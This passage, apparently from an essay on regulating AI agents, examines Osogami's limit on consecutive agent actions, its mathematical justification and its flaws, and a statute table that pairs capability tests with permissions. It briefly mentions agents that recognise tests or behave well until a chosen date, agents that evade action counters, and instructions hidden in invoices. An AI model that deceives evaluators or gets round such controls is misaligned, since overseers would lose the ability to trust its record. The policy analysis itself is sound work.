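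A stronger model isn't always riskier. It may be much better at ignoring an instruction that a fraudster has hidden in an invoice. A law that automatically added duties for stronger models would sometimes penalise a company for choosing the safer one. A more sensible law would require new tests of the agent whenever its model changes. The supplier knows when that happens, but the law would have to specify how large an update counts as a change. Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to avoid this "new model" problem.

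### Limiting how long an agent acts alone

Osogami, who proposes counting an agent's actions instead of computing operations, would regulate agents by how far they operate without a human, regardless of how developers built them. He reasons that designers can leave out any action that would be catastrophic alone, such as launching a nuclear weapon, but that an agent might still cause harm through thousands of normally harmless steps chosen to work together, such as searching the web or using an outside program.

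Under the proposal, each type of agent would have its own list of permitted actions and its own limit on how many it could take in a row, instead of being placed on a fixed scale of autonomy levels. A regulator could set a lower limit for agents that control machinery than for agents that write reports. Before deployment, the company would submit the list, the limit, how it counts actions, and evidence that sequences shorter than the limit are safe.

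Osogami also gives a mathematical argument for raising the limit one step at a time. Suppose every sequence of actions *x* has an unknown risk score *g*(*x*), and a sequence is acceptable if its score is zero or less. Suppose too that similar sequences have similar scores:

|*g*(*x*) − *g*(*y*)| ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

Here *d* is the distance between two sequences, which in the simplest version is the difference in their lengths. If all sequences of 99 actions score −1 or lower, then no sequence of 100 can score above zero, so the regulator can allow 100. Before it can allow 101, agents have to work at the new limit long enough to show that sequences of 100 also score −1 or lower.

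The weak point is the assumption that one more action changes the risk only slightly. An agent could spend 99 actions writing a program and use the hundredth to release it to every customer. A company could remove "release" from the list of actions, but many useful agents need that action.

The evidence would also be weak for the disasters Osogami most wants to prevent. If agents complete 10,000 sequences without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 0.03%. That rate may be acceptable for refunds, but it is far too high for a catastrophe. Osogami warns that an agent could recognise a test, or behave well until a chosen date. A clean record would be weak evidence that such an agent is safe.

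Counting also raises practical problems. Suppose the invoice agent takes eight actions per refund, handles 1,000 refunds a month and has a limit of 20 actions. If the count resets with each refund, the agent never reaches the limit. If it carries over between refunds, a person has to step in 400 times a month and will probably stop reading the requests. Osogami would count the combined actions of agents that work together, but he has no solution for agents that help one another without coordinating.

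He suggests that an agent could keep its own count and shut itself down at the limit. Putting the counter in the surrounding software would be safer, for the same reason that the payment cap belongs there. He accepts that the rule can't stop malicious evasion and relies on penalties for that. The rule would also slow the spread of autonomous agents, which he intends.

Osogami's proposal combines permissions, set out as a list of actions, with a rough measure of how much an agent could achieve by using them. It does much less about dangerous text. Osogami gives generating a document as an example of an acceptable action and suggests that a model's internal reasoning need not count, so a model could discover a flaw in a cipher and write it down in a single action.

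### A rule with two questions

A statute could include separate tests for what a model can do and what its operator lets it do. The capability tests would work best if they were narrow and covered named dangers, such as breaking into computers, because a "human-level" test would bring back all the disputes over which people and tasks to use for comparison.

| | Few permissions | Broad permissions |
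|---|---|---|
| **No named dangerous ability found** | Example: a memo summariser. Duty: reassess it before connecting any tool | Example: the invoice agent on an ordinary model. Duty: enforce spending caps in the payment software |
| **Dangerous ability found** | Example: an unreleased model that finds flaws in cryptography. Duty: protect the weights and the findings | Example: an agent that can change live systems, running on a model that can break into computers. Duty: pass independent tests of the whole agent before deployment |

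The tests in the last cell could follow Tsipursky's advice to evaluate agents in conditions that resemble deployment. Evaluators would check, for example, whether agents coordinate with one another, use tools in unintended ways or carry on after their task has changed. He says the aim is to learn "which capabilities become dangerous when paired with real authority", which neither a benchmark score nor a list of permissions can show.

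A law that applied only to systems with both a dangerous ability and broad permissions would miss the cryptography model, and also an ordinary agent that deletes a company's records. Multiplying a capability score by a permission score would have a similar flaw, because a model with no permissions would score zero however dangerous its answers were. It would be better for each test to impose its own duties, with extra duties for systems that meet both. Permission-based duties, such as a spending cap on agents, would then apply even if a company spent months disputing its model's capability test results.

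Several of the earlier definitional problems also apply to the table. To decide whether a model is dangerously persuasive, for example, a regulator would have to choose whom to compare it with, how long its messages can be and when to measure their effect. AI beat coached debaters at full speed and tied with them at human speed, and its persuasive effect was large on the day but small some months later. A regulator could justify a different row of the table with each of these results.

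The statute would also have to specify whether it classifies trained networks or products, since Fable and Mythos could fall in different rows for some duties.

The columns are no easier to define, because an agent that can run code or send requests to other programs may be able to do more than its list of permissions shows. In borderline cases, the law could presume that an agent has broad permissions unless its operator can show otherwise, as suggested earlier for permissions that spread.

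The bottom row could also come to include a very large number of systems. If most ordinary models soon have at least one dangerous ability, thousands of shops with a refund agent would need independent tests, and there would be far too few testers. Suppliers could have a standard configuration tested once for all their customers, and only a business that grants the agent more than the standard permissions would need a new test.

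Finally, different companies usually have to answer the two questions. The furniture shop can't test a model for dangerous abilities. The developer can, but it can't see what a customer has connected to the model. The law would have to require developers to publish which row each model falls in and to tell customers when an update changes it. The shop could then look up the row and would need to answer only the question about permissions, using what it knows about its own accounts.
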